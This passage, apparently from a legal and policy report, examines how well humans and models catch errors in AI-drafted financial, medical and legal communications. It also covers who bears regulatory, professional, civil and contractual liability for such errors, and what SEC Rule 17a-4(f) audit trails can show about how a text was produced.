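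*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, argues that as models become more accurate, checking their text can take more effort because the remaining errors are rarer. It gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications after AI speeds up development. If better screening halves the error rate, the agency still approves 50% more harmful products than before.

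If 1% of the fund emails contain a fault and each email takes five minutes to review, a perfect reviewer spends more than eight hours for each fault found. A reviewer who catches only a third of the faults, as Biro's doctors did, spends 25 hours. If a better model brings the fault rate down to 0.1%, that same reviewer spends 250 hours. A firm will be tempted to stop reviewing at that point, and it may be right to if it counts only its own costs, but the client who buys a fund without knowing about the fee bears most of the loss.

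#### Errors of omission

A reviewer can check a false statement against a source, but nothing in the draft points to an omission. Williams argues that the only way to find an omission in a legal draft is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* similarly concludes that missing information in AI summaries of patient records is harder to detect than invented information.

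Regulators of financial and medical marketing often care most about omissions. As with the liver warning, a reviewer can look for omissions by checking the draft against a list of required items, as long as the list doesn't come from the model that wrote the draft.

Review works much better when the reviewer already knows what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools in healthcare, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor checking such a note remembers the consultation, whereas a principal checking an email about a client's fund has often never spoken to the client.

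### Warnings, sources and forced steps

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies and found the weakest and most mixed results for general warnings that AI makes mistakes. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. More specific descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked promising, improving people's checking in three kinds of task. A firm that knows its model often confuses two share classes of a fund should probably tell its reviewers so.

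Links to sources help more, but their form matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the US public to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. A third of participants could open the full article, a third saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw a model's explanation.

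| What participants saw | Time per answer | Answers judged correctly | Answers accepted as right | Wrong answers caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three matching passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% |
| A model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 40% |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it, since 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, and a firm that measured only accuracy and speed would choose the explanations. But people who saw explanations accepted nearly every answer, so they did well on correct answers and missed most of the wrong ones. They also gave the explanations the highest average usefulness score.

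The experiment has limits. The participants had no professional stake in the result, and the researchers had prompted the model to justify each answer, which is close to the worst case. When an answer drew on several parts of an article, participants were more accurate with the full text than with the explanations, and probably more accurate than with the passages.

Two other experiments support the same conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of presenting an AI assistant's work to people rating whether statements were true. Showing only the evidence and search results raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% on items the model got right, without lowering it on items the model got wrong. The kinds of help that raised accuracy most when the model was right lowered it most when the model was wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026),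 people who saw a model's wrong answers to hard questions adopted them more than half the time.

This suggests that a drafting assistant should show the relevant line of the fee table beside each sentence about fees and omit any message that the draft "appears compliant". Clinicians seem to like such designs. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, they gave high usability scores to a tool that opens the source behind each sentence. But the popularity of the explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment shows that liking a tool doesn't necessarily mean catching more errors with it.

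Some designers make people stop and think before they can accept an output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such steps with people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts for five projects, three of which contained planted errors. Averaged across the versions tested, participants' feedback was generally still less accurate on the projects with errors. Requiring an edit also has a weakness, since the doctors in Biro's study often edited a draft without correcting its mistake.

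Practice with feedback may do more to help reviewers catch errors. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images for rewards. In every group, 20% of the ordinary images were cancerous, but the researchers varied the share among the test images on which people received feedback. People whose test images were half cancerous missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images but raised more false alarms. A brokerage could copy this by planting faulty emails in a principal's queue fairly often and telling the principal afterwards which ones were faulty. The extra false alarms would take time to resolve, but holding back a sound email does much less harm than passing a misleading one.

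AI can also make reviewers better at checking documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court filings met the requirements for a judgment against someone who hadn't responded to a lawsuit. With an assistant that cited the relevant documents, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they worked 24% to 34% faster. The authors found no evidence that the assisted reviewers missed more. The reviewers knew in advance which requirements to check, but a principal reading a free-form email may not.

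### Models as reviewers

The earlier calculation for a mailing of 10,000 emails assumed a reviewing model that catches 90% of faulty emails and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Measured results on legal and scientific texts are worse. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. GPT-5, the best of them, caught 84.4% of the errors when it could search for sources. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. All five models struggled with subtle errors.

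*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a model that checked published AI research papers for mistakes. Human researchers confirmed 83.2% of the mistakes it flagged in 60 papers, but in a separate test it caught only 60.0% of 90 planted mistakes, and 55.9% of those in ordinary text. Newer models probably do better on both measures. A firm still has to balance missed errors against false alarms, and when checking for misleading fund emails it should usually accept more false alarms.

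How many errors a model catches depends on how much it checks as well as how capable it is. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had a Claude model review AI-written briefs with planted defects and limited how many lines it could look up. The model caught none of the 25 faulty drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine.

In a related test, the prompt specified 3 minutes for each lookup and a loss of 10 hours for each missed error. Checking all nine lines of a draft then takes 27 minutes, which saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 minutes out of 600). In almost every review, the model checked either every line or none, and it switched near that break-even point. A firm that tells its reviewing model to save time and that errors are rare could therefore unknowingly stop it from checking anything. Requiring a lookup for every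 figure, whatever the expected error rate, would prevent this.

Promotional text is probably harder for a model to review than citations, because a program can look up whether a case exists or whether a fee is 2%, but not whether an email overemphasizes a fund's growth. The measured catch rates should therefore apply best to the factual parts of an advertisement, such as fees, returns and required warnings.

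Using a model as a filter could also make the human reviewer better. In the earlier example, the model flags 585 emails for a person to review, and 90 of them are faulty. That is 15% of the queue instead of 1%, so the prevalence effect should be weaker. The reviewer should see which sentence the model flagged and the source it conflicts with. A reviewer who knows that the model has cleared an email is likely to approve it without checking it carefully, so a random sample of cleared emails should reach the reviewer mixed in with the flagged ones and without the model's verdict.

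### Errors in unaided drafts

People also leave things out of their own drafts, so comparing AI drafts with human ones is more informative than comparing them with a perfect draft. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* does this with simulated patient records. Clinicians who rated the summaries found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's and 12 in those written by other clinicians. They gave the AI's summary the higher overall rating in 25 of 70 cases, often because the clinician's had left something out.

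This result weakens the case for treating AI drafts as specially dangerous, but it doesn't show that review works or account for how a draft's errors can influence the reviewer. A doctor who writes a reply has to work out what is wrong with the patient, while a doctor who approves one can skip that step. In the ketoacidosis case, some of the doctors who approved the advice about a stomach bug might have recognized the symptoms if they had written the reply themselves. Biro's study can't distinguish them from doctors who would have missed the symptoms anyway.

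Checking also takes time that firms tend to leave out of the comparison. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on research that used 146,000 patient-doctor conversations and found that mistakes in AI drafts can use up some of the time the drafts should save. A practice that schedules doctors as if every draft were sound leaves them without the time they need to find the errors.

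The useful comparison is between people writing unaided with their usual checks and people reviewing AI drafts under their actual time pressure. A brokerage could run this comparison in a few weeks by having brokers write 200 emails, having principals review 200 AI drafts, and having someone who doesn't know which is which count the emails with missing fees. With 200 emails in each group, the firm could detect a large difference, such as 5% against 15%, but not a small one.

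## Who is liable when an AI-drafted communication breaks the rules

When a reviewer misses an error and the text goes out, the firm, several of its staff and the vendor that supplied the model may all be held responsible, though by different people and under different rules. The consequences fall into four categories.

| Consequence | Who brings it | Who can bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory discipline, such as a fine or a ban from the industry | FINRA, the SEC, the FDA | The firm, and individuals who sent, approved or failed to supervise the text |
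| Professional discipline, such as a suspended license | State courts and bars, medical boards | The lawyer or doctor who sent or signed the text, and sometimes a lawyer who supervised them |
| Civil damages | The injured client or patient | The firm, the professional and, more rarely, the vendor |
| Recovery under a contract | A firm that has paid for the error | The vendor, up to whatever the contract allows |

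One error can lead to all four. A broker that repays a misled client can still face a FINRA fine, and a lawyer whose firm pays the damages can still lose their license. The vendor is missing from the first two rows because FINRA's rules apply only to its member firms and the people who work in their securities business, and a software company doesn't hold a law or medical license.

### The professional answers for the text

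FINRA stated in May 2024, in answer D.8 of its published questions on Rule 2210, that a firm is responsible for what it sends out, whether a person or a model wrote it. The answer covers supervision and recordkeeping as well as content. A note adds that a broker who uses AI to recommend a security to a retail customer must also comply with Regulation Best Interest.

Under Rule 2210, a firm may not "make" any false or misleading statement, and this ban does not mention knowledge. A separate ban covers publishing or distributing a communication that the firm "knows or has reason to know" contains an untrue statement of a material fact. A firm might argue that the model made the email and the firm only distributed it, so FINRA would have to show that the firm had reason to know of the error. Answer D.8 makes this argument hard to sustain because it treats AI-generated text as the firm's own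 communication. Even if FINRA did have to show reason to know, the firm's defense might fail, because a firm whose tests had shown that 1% of its emails were faulty would find it hard to deny that it had reason to know.

A lawyer can break Model Rule 7.1's ban on misleading claims without knowing that a claim is false. The Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 advice leaves doctors responsible for care they give with AI. State boards don't have to follow that advice, but they already license individual doctors and have no power over an AI model.

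Drug companies face the strictest liability. Under federal law, a drug is "misbranded" if its labeling or prescription drug advertising is misleading, and introducing a misbranded drug into interstate commerce is a crime even if nobody meant to mislead. Individual executives can be convicted too. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse that other people ran, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. The same statute covers drug promotion. Prosecutors would be unlikely to bring a case over one bad sentence in an advertisement, but if they did, it would not be a defense that an AI model wrote it.

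Under section 13-77-102 of Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the legislature amended in 2026, it is no defense that generative AI "made the violative statement", undertook the violative act or helped to further the violation. The original wording in Utah Code (2024) ruled out the same three defenses.

The current text applies only to statutes that Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, so it doesn't reach FINRA's rules or the state bar's. It defines generative AI as systems that simulate conversation with a consumer and produce unscripted output "with limited or no human oversight". A clinic's chatbot fits that definition, but an advertisement that a model drafts and a manager edits probably doesn't. The clinic is still responsible for its own advertisements under ordinary law.

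A neighboring section, which matters more to doctors, requires people in many state-licensed occupations to meet all of their occupation's requirements when they provide services through generative AI. They must also prominently disclose the AI before a high-risk interaction, such as one that gives medical advice. The division can fine a violator up to $2,500 for each violation. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 256*, a 2026 bill, would also prevent defendants in libel and slander cases from using AI as a defense.

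### When it matters how careful the firm was

FINRA doesn't have to prove carelessness, any more than intent, to establish that an email was misleading, though both affect the penalty.

Liability for failure to supervise depends only on how carefully the firm supervised. FINRA recently fined a firm $500,000 for not reviewing more than 3.5 million staff emails, according to LeapRate's *First Citizens Investor Services Fined by FINRA* (2026). The missing review was a violation whether or not any of the emails misled a customer. The fine comes to about 14 cents an email, less than it would cost to pay someone to read one. But the firm could have complied without paying for every email to be read, because the rules let it review correspondence according to risk.

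Reasonable procedures can also be a defense. Under the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC can't hold a supervisor liable for someone else's violation if two conditions hold:

- The firm had procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation as far as practicable.
- The supervisor carried out their own duties under those procedures and had no reasonable cause to believe that others were ignoring them.

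This defense assumes that a human subordinate broke the law. It works well for a supervisor whose broker told a model to play down a withdrawal fee, if the firm had sampled the broker's emails and followed up on warning signs. It fits a chatbot badly because, when software gives a customer a wrong answer, there may be no subordinate who committed a violation, and the false statement is the firm's own.

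Individuals at a brokerage can be liable for different failures. The broker who sends a misleading email has broken Rule 2210 personally, because FINRA's rules apply to a firm's associated persons as well as to the firm. A principal who approved the email can be charged with approving it. A chief compliance officer usually advises rather than supervises, and FINRA said in Regulatory Notice 22-10 (2022) that it will bring a supervision case against one only if the firm has given them supervisory duties. A firm that names its compliance officer as the reviewer of AI-drafted emails may therefore expose the officer to a new personal liability.

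FINRA's July 2026 proposal would change who could be held liable. Where no principal has to approve a text before use, FINRA could not fault a principal for approving it and would look instead at whoever designed the review procedures and whoever was supposed to carry them out.

Civil claims usually depend on negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The person suing must also prove that the failure caused a loss. A client who received a misleading email about a fund but never invested in it has no damages to claim, although FINRA could still fine the firm over the email.

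### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known civil decision about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian small-claims body. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's web page on the subject said that customers could not apply after traveling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

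The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement.
5. The customer lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything there.

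The chatbot's answer linked to the correct page, but this didn't help the airline. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. FINRA similarly says that a link to a correction doesn't cure a false post.

Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and should have paid C$979.48, so the damages were C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the order to C$812.02.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, is weak authority. It doesn't bind other courts, and Hedley (2024), in a message to fellow legal scholars, described it as a low-level decision that analyzed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it had used. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been an older scripted program. The tribunal also didn't discuss what testing would have counted as reasonable care.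 It inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it.

A broker or clinic that can't show how it checked its chatbot may be found negligent even if no expert explains what it should have done. Good evidence of testing might give it a defense that Air Canada never tried.

In the United States, few published decisions are likely to settle who is liable when a broker's AI-drafted communication breaks the rules. Most account agreements require disputes to go to FINRA arbitration, and arbitrators seldom explain their decisions. An investor who sues for federal securities fraud must prove intent or something close to it, such as recklessness, and overlooking an error in a draft usually doesn't meet that standard.

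### Sanctions for invented citations

Courts have ruled far more often on AI-drafted legal briefs that cite nonexistent cases than on AI-drafted advertising. These decisions are the largest body of rulings on who is liable when a professional sends out unchecked AI output.

Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI-faked cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions worldwide at the end of December 2025. By October 2026 it was 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in a little over nine months of 2026.

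Most of those cases did not end in a serious penalty. The database lists a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases, or about 20%. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. Some of these amounts are the other side's legal fees rather than fines. The counts don't measure how common the problem is, because they leave out false citations that no judge noticed.

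#### Who paid in Kansas

Under federal Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), in the US District Court for the District of Kansas, five lawyers put their names to briefs containing invented quotations and at least one invented case. The judge found that all five had broken the rule and set sanctions based on each lawyer's role.

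| Role | What the lawyer did | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Main drafter | Used ChatGPT, checked nothing and didn't tell the others | $5,000 fine, removal from the case, and an order to report himself to state disciplinary authorities |
| Partner | Signed without reading, having left on vacation days earlier | $3,000 fine |
| Lead lawyer and head of the firm | Signed without reading | $3,000 fine, and an order to introduce checking procedures at the firm |
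| Most junior lawyer | Drafted some sections, with no authority over the others | No further sanction |

The judge also sanctioned the local lawyer, who had read both briefs on the day they were due but checked no citations.

The two partners argued that their firm banned AI for court filings and that they had no reason to think a lawyer from another firm had used it. The judge rejected this because a ban with no training, enforcement or checking gave the court no assurance that it wouldn't happen again. The drafter promised never to use AI to find cases. The judge found that insufficient too, because the drafter's violation was using a tool he didn't understand and failing to check its results.

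The partners were in much the same position as a principal who clicks "approve" on a batch of fund emails. The partners didn't write the false text or know about it, but they paid more than half as much as the man who produced it.

#### Who paid in Delaware

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, reached a different result for a firm with better procedures. In January 2026 a lawyer in the case filed a brief with AI-generated errors, then a "corrected" version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The judge wrote that a lawyer can't meet the duty to check by "relying on a paralegal, much less on an artificial intelligence program". Under the court's rules, a law firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances.

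Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a law firm whose court filing led to a $2,500 penalty. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics before the filing. The lawyer who signed the filing, who also chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had to pay the penalty himself, although he had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The firm paid nothing.

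The two cases suggest that a policy is a better defense when training and checking support it. The two partners' Texas firm in the Kansas case had a prohibition with no training or checking behind it, while the Delaware firm had a review step and a record of training. Neither policy caught the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American law firm, also had policies that failed to prevent AI errors in a filing. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes the firm's April 2026 letter to a bankruptcy court about the errors, in which it referred to its "comprehensive policies and training requirements". Good procedures can protect a firm from a penalty without protecting the person who relied on the text.

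Supervisors can be liable for communications they didn't sign. In an appeal over invented citations, Judge Glickman wrote in a concurring opinion that supervising lawyers may be accountable "if training and oversight have been neglected", according to ComplexDiscovery.

#### What lawyers did afterwards

Courts seem to care a good deal about how the lawyer behaves once someone finds the error. In August 2026, a judge of the US District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who admitted using language models to ease the workload at his small firm and expressed regret. In another Delaware case, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated conduct rules but made only two of them pay $3,000. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

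Dishonesty about AI errors leads to much heavier penalties. The Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer on 24 November 2026 for being dishonest about four invented cases and for other misconduct, including neglecting clients, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The AI citations alone might have brought a lighter penalty. In Ontario, a lawyer had to pay the professional regulator $31,150 in costs, the highest such amount in Canada according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

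Sometimes the client also loses the case. A New York federal judge imposed "case-terminating sanctions" over false AI citations and then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). A client who loses this way would have a strong malpractice claim, but only if the original case was worth something.

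### Enforcement over AI-drafted marketing

As of early December 2026, neither FINRA nor the SEC appears to have publicly disciplined a firm for a misleading communication written by a language model. Risk Management Magazine's *How Regulatory Enforcement Is Shaping AI Compliance on Wall Street* (2026) notes that both have made generative AI a standing examination priority and are applying their existing rules to it.

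The closest cases involve text that other people wrote or that may have had nothing to do with AI:

- In 2024, FINRA fined M1 Finance $850,000 over influencers' posts that were unbalanced, exaggerated or misleading. It was FINRA's first formal disciplinary case about supervising influencers, and it shows that a firm can pay heavily for words it didn't write.
- In September 2025, the SEC charged the adviser Meridian Financial over a website claim that it refused all conflicts of interest. Its own regulatory filing listed several. PLI, a legal education organization, reports that the SEC found no reasonable basis for the claim and also cited failures in recordkeeping and compliance.
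- In 2024, the SEC brought cases against two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about *using* AI. They are often cited as AI enforcement, but the AI was the subject of the claims, not their author.

A model could easily write Meridian's sentence, "We refuse all conflicts of interest," because similar reassuring lines appear on many advisers' websites, and so in the text that models learn from.

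The lack of cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because a regulator can prove that an advertisement is misleading without finding out who or what drafted it. Some published cases may therefore involve AI drafts that nobody mentioned. Charlotin's database covers only court and tribunal decisions about hallucinated material, so it would miss a state bar's private warning about a web page or a medical board's inquiry into a clinic's advertisement.

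### The vendor

FINRA's Regulatory Notice 21-29 (2021) reminded brokerage firms that they remain responsible for work they outsource to vendors and must supervise it. These duties apply even if a firm doesn't know that a vendor's product contains a language model. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *FINRA's GenAI Playbook*, warns that many vendors have added generative AI without clearly telling their customers, and advises firms to ask.

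A firm that has paid for a model's error can try to recover the money from the vendor under their contract, but standard terms for AI services commonly make this difficult. They disclaim any warranty that output is accurate, make the customer responsible for checking it, and cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid over the previous year. If the vendor does promise to cover the customer's losses (an indemnity), the promise usually applies to copyright claims, not misleading statements.

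Suppose 100 of the 10,000 fund emails leave out the withdrawal fee, and each of those clients invests $20,000 and later pays a 5% fee to leave. Together, the clients lose $100,000. If the firm pays the vendor $30,000 a year and the contract has the usual cap of one year's fees, the firm can recover at most $30,000. It may recover nothing if the contract required it to check the emails. A large bank can negotiate better terms, such as a higher cap for regulatory losses, but a ten-person brokerage generally can't.

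Even if a contract entitles a firm to reimbursement, the SEC's settlements usually forbid it to recover a civil penalty from an insurer or anyone else. A firm also can't simply pass the risk on to its clients. In the Global Predictions case, the SEC objected to a "hedge clause", a term in the client contract that limited the adviser's liability, according to PLANADVISER.

#### Suing the vendor directly

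Vendors are best placed to reduce the errors, which is the strongest argument for holding them directly liable. A vendor can test its model on a million fee questions, while each customer can test a few hundred. If customers bear the whole loss, the vendor has less reason to spend money on accuracy. The counterargument is that the vendor doesn't know what its customer will ask for or who will read the result. The broker who told the model not to dwell on Mrs Ortiz's fee caused the omission, and the vendor could hardly have prevented it without refusing many harmless requests for brevity.

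American law currently favors the vendor in most respects. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that, under the main federal securities fraud rule, the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it. The Court compared a statement's drafter to a speechwriter, whose words belong to the speaker. By that reasoning, a broker is the maker of the statements in its emails, even if it sends an AI's drafts unchanged. A client could still sue the vendor for negligence or product liability, but many states limit both claims when the only harm is lost money.

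Vendors face more legal risk for what they claim about their products. The Federal Trade Commission required DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 over claims it couldn't support. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' records for hospitals, over the hallucination rate it advertised. A firm that chose a drafting tool because of a published accuracy figure should keep a copy of that figure.

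The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will give some injured people a more direct way to get compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person can claim against the manufacturer of a defective system without proving negligence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and harm such as injury and property damage, but not purely financial loss. A patient injured by a defective medical chatbot might therefore be able to claim under it, but an investor who paid an undisclosed fee could not.

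### The four cases

If some of a broker's 10,000 AI-drafted emails mislead clients by leaving out the withdrawal fee, the firm answers to FINRA for each of those emails, however good its testing was. If the firm also had no reasonable system for sampling the emails, it faces a separate charge of failing to supervise. A principal who approved the mailing after reading only the prompt could be liable for that approval. A broker who asked for the fee to be played down could be liable for the most serious misconduct of anyone involved. Clients who lost money would claim against the firm, probably in arbitration. The AI vendor owes at most what its contract provides.

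**The law firm's invented success rate.** In most states the bar disciplines individual lawyers, so the lawyer responsible for the page would be the first to face discipline. Under the supervision rules described above, a partner who knowingly left the figure up, or managing lawyers who had no checks on marketing, may also face discipline. A client could sue but would have to prove that the figure led them to hire the firm and that another firm would have done better, which is hard. The assistant who typed the prompt has no license to lose, but the firm may still dismiss them.

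**The drug advertisement.** The company answers to the FDA, which would most likely start with a letter demanding that it withdraw or correct the text. The medical, legal and regulatory reviewers who approved the liver sentence would normally answer only to their employer. A patient with liver damage could bring a state-law claim for failure to warn, but in most states the company's duty is to warn the prescribing doctor, so the claim would probably fail if the doctor had read the full warning in the labeling. In the United Kingdom, the PMCPA would rule against the company, and the doctor or pharmacist who certified the text could also have to explain it to their professional regulator.

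A doctor who sends a patient an AI-drafted reply answers to the medical board for it. The patient can also sue the doctor and the clinic or hospital that employs them, but must show that the reply fell below the standard of care and caused an injury. A doctor who approved a draft that mistook ketoacidosis for a stomach bug might cite Biro's simulation, in which at least 13 of 20 doctors missed the error in each faulty draft, and argue that a reasonable doctor could have missed it too. That argument should fail, because the fair comparison is with a doctor who read the patient's message, and the message described the symptoms. The simulation would do more to help a patient who sued the hospital. It is published evidence that doctors often miss such errors, so a hospital that introduced the tool without extra checks would have to explain why it thought its own doctors would do better.

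## What an audit trail of AI drafting can show

When an AI-drafted email misleads a client, the consequences for the broker, the principal and the firm depend on facts that aren't in the email, such as whether the broker asked the model to play down the withdrawal fee, whether the model had the current fee table, and whether the principal read the text before approving it. An investigator can find some of these facts in an audit trail, the time-stamped history of who or what created, changed, approved and sent a text. Most of the clear legal requirements cover only the last steps in that history.

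### The parts of a full trail

A full trail of one AI-drafted email has ten parts. "Retrieved documents" are material the firm's software looks up and adds to the prompt, such as a fee table. "Settings" include the temperature and any standing instructions the software adds to every prompt without showing the user. The last column applies to US broker-dealers.

| Part | Question it answers | Do ordinary tools keep it? | Does a rule require it? |
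|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What did the broker ask for? | Often, as chat history that the user may be able to delete | Disputed |
| Retrieved documents | What facts did the model have? | Usually a link or file name, seldom a copy | Only in part: the firm must note the source of a statistical table or chart |
| Model and version | Which system wrote the draft? | Often the product name, less often the exact version | No |
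| Settings | What else shaped the draft? | Seldom | No |
| Output | What did the model write? | Often | Yes if a customer receives it, otherwise disputed |
| Edits | What did people change? | Word processors often do, email programs seldom | Generally no |
| Reviewer | Who checked the text? | Approval software does, chat tools don't | Yes, for approved retail communications and reviewed correspondence |
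| Decision | Did the reviewer approve it, and when? | Approval software does | Approvals yes, rejections generally no |
| Final text | What did the client receive? | Email archives do, chatbots vary | Yes |
| Recipients | Who received it? | Yes for email, no for a public web page | Yes for messages, as part of each copy |

A broker-dealer that follows every undisputed recordkeeping rule can show an examiner the email a client received, but may have no record of how the broker and the model produced it. FINRA suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and track model versions, but its list doesn't mention model settings or the documents the model retrieved. Without those documents, a firm can't tell whether the model misread a fee table or correctly copied an outdated one.

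A firm that keeps both the AI output and the final text doesn't need a separate log of edits, because software can compare the two. The comparison won't show who made each change if several people worked on the draft.

Time stamps can show that a reviewer approved a message without reading it. A principal who opened a 400-word email at 14:02:10 and approved it at 14:02:19 did not have time to read it. If the email was open for three minutes, the time stamps can't show whether the principal read it or was doing something else.

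Doctors and lawyers have no comparable list of required details. Federal privacy rules require clinics to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient information, so a clinic can usually tell who opened a patient's chart. These rules don't require the clinic to keep the model's draft of a reply.

### Rule 17a-4(f) step by step

SEC Rule 17a-4(f) governs how broker-dealers store the electronic records that other provisions require them to keep. The SEC adopted it in 1997, when firms used optical disks. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2021) explains that nobody could alter or erase data once a firm had burned it onto such a disk. The rule required all electronic storage to have this property, which the industry calls WORM, for "write once, read many".

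In 2003 the SEC accepted rewritable disks if built-in hardware and software codes prevented any change during the retention period, and in 2019 it accepted software alone. Restricting who can open a folder is not enough, because it only makes alteration less likely.

Brokers disliked WORM storage because many of them kept a second copy of their records purely to satisfy the rule. Examiners usually asked for records from the firms' everyday systems instead, unless they suspected that someone had altered a record. The SEC therefore added an alternative in 2022. Under the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the rule works as follows:

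1. The firm stores each record either in WORM form or in a system with a complete time-stamped audit trail. It can use WORM for emails and an audit trail for its customer database.
2. An audit trail must include every modification and deletion, the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes the record, and, "if applicable", the identity of the individual who did it. It must also include whatever else is needed to re-create the original.
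3. The system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately, and the firm must have a backup system or a similar safeguard.
4. The firm must be able to produce any record immediately, and to download it with its trail in a form that people can read and in a common electronic format.
5. A senior officer or an outside party must promise in writing to give regulators access if the firm fails to.

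If someone at the firm tries to add a sentence about the withdrawal fee to the archived email to Mrs Ortiz a year later, WORM storage would prevent the change. An audit-trail system may allow it, but the firm must still be able to produce the email she received and show who made the change and when.

Trade associations had asked for a looser standard under which firms would have "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused, explaining in the Federal Register (2022) that the audit trail requirement sets a specific, testable outcome. An examiner can ask a firm to alter a dummy record and then produce the original.

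Investment advisers have a looser rule than brokers. Advisers must limit access to their electronic records and reasonably safeguard them from loss, alteration and destruction, so a restricted folder that doesn't satisfy the broker rule might be enough for an adviser.

#### The trail starts with the final record

A system that satisfies Rule 17a-4(f) generally doesn't document how a model drafted an email. The SEC's 2021 proposal would have required firms to be able to re-create "interim iterations" of a record, but the SEC deleted the phrase after commenters asked when the trail had to begin. It explained that the audit-trail requirement applies to final records, not to drafts that no other rule requires the firm to keep.

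The SEC explained what an audit trail must cover using the example of the blotter, a broker's daily list of trades. A firm's system may update the underlying data all day, but the audit trail has to cover only the finished daily record. By the same logic, the audit trail for an AI-drafted email begins when the broker sends it. If a prompt is itself a record, however, the firm must keep it either with an audit trail or in a format that can't be rewritten or erased. A chat history that the broker can permanently delete meets neither requirement.

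### "The identity of the individual" when a model changes the text

The SEC's proposal would have required the trail to identify "the individual(s)" who created, modified or deleted a record. One commenter pointed out that these actions are often taken by an automated process rather than a person. The SEC added "if applicable" to the requirement and wrote that the time-stamp requirement covers both human and automated actions. A firm can use a unique identifier instead of a person's name.

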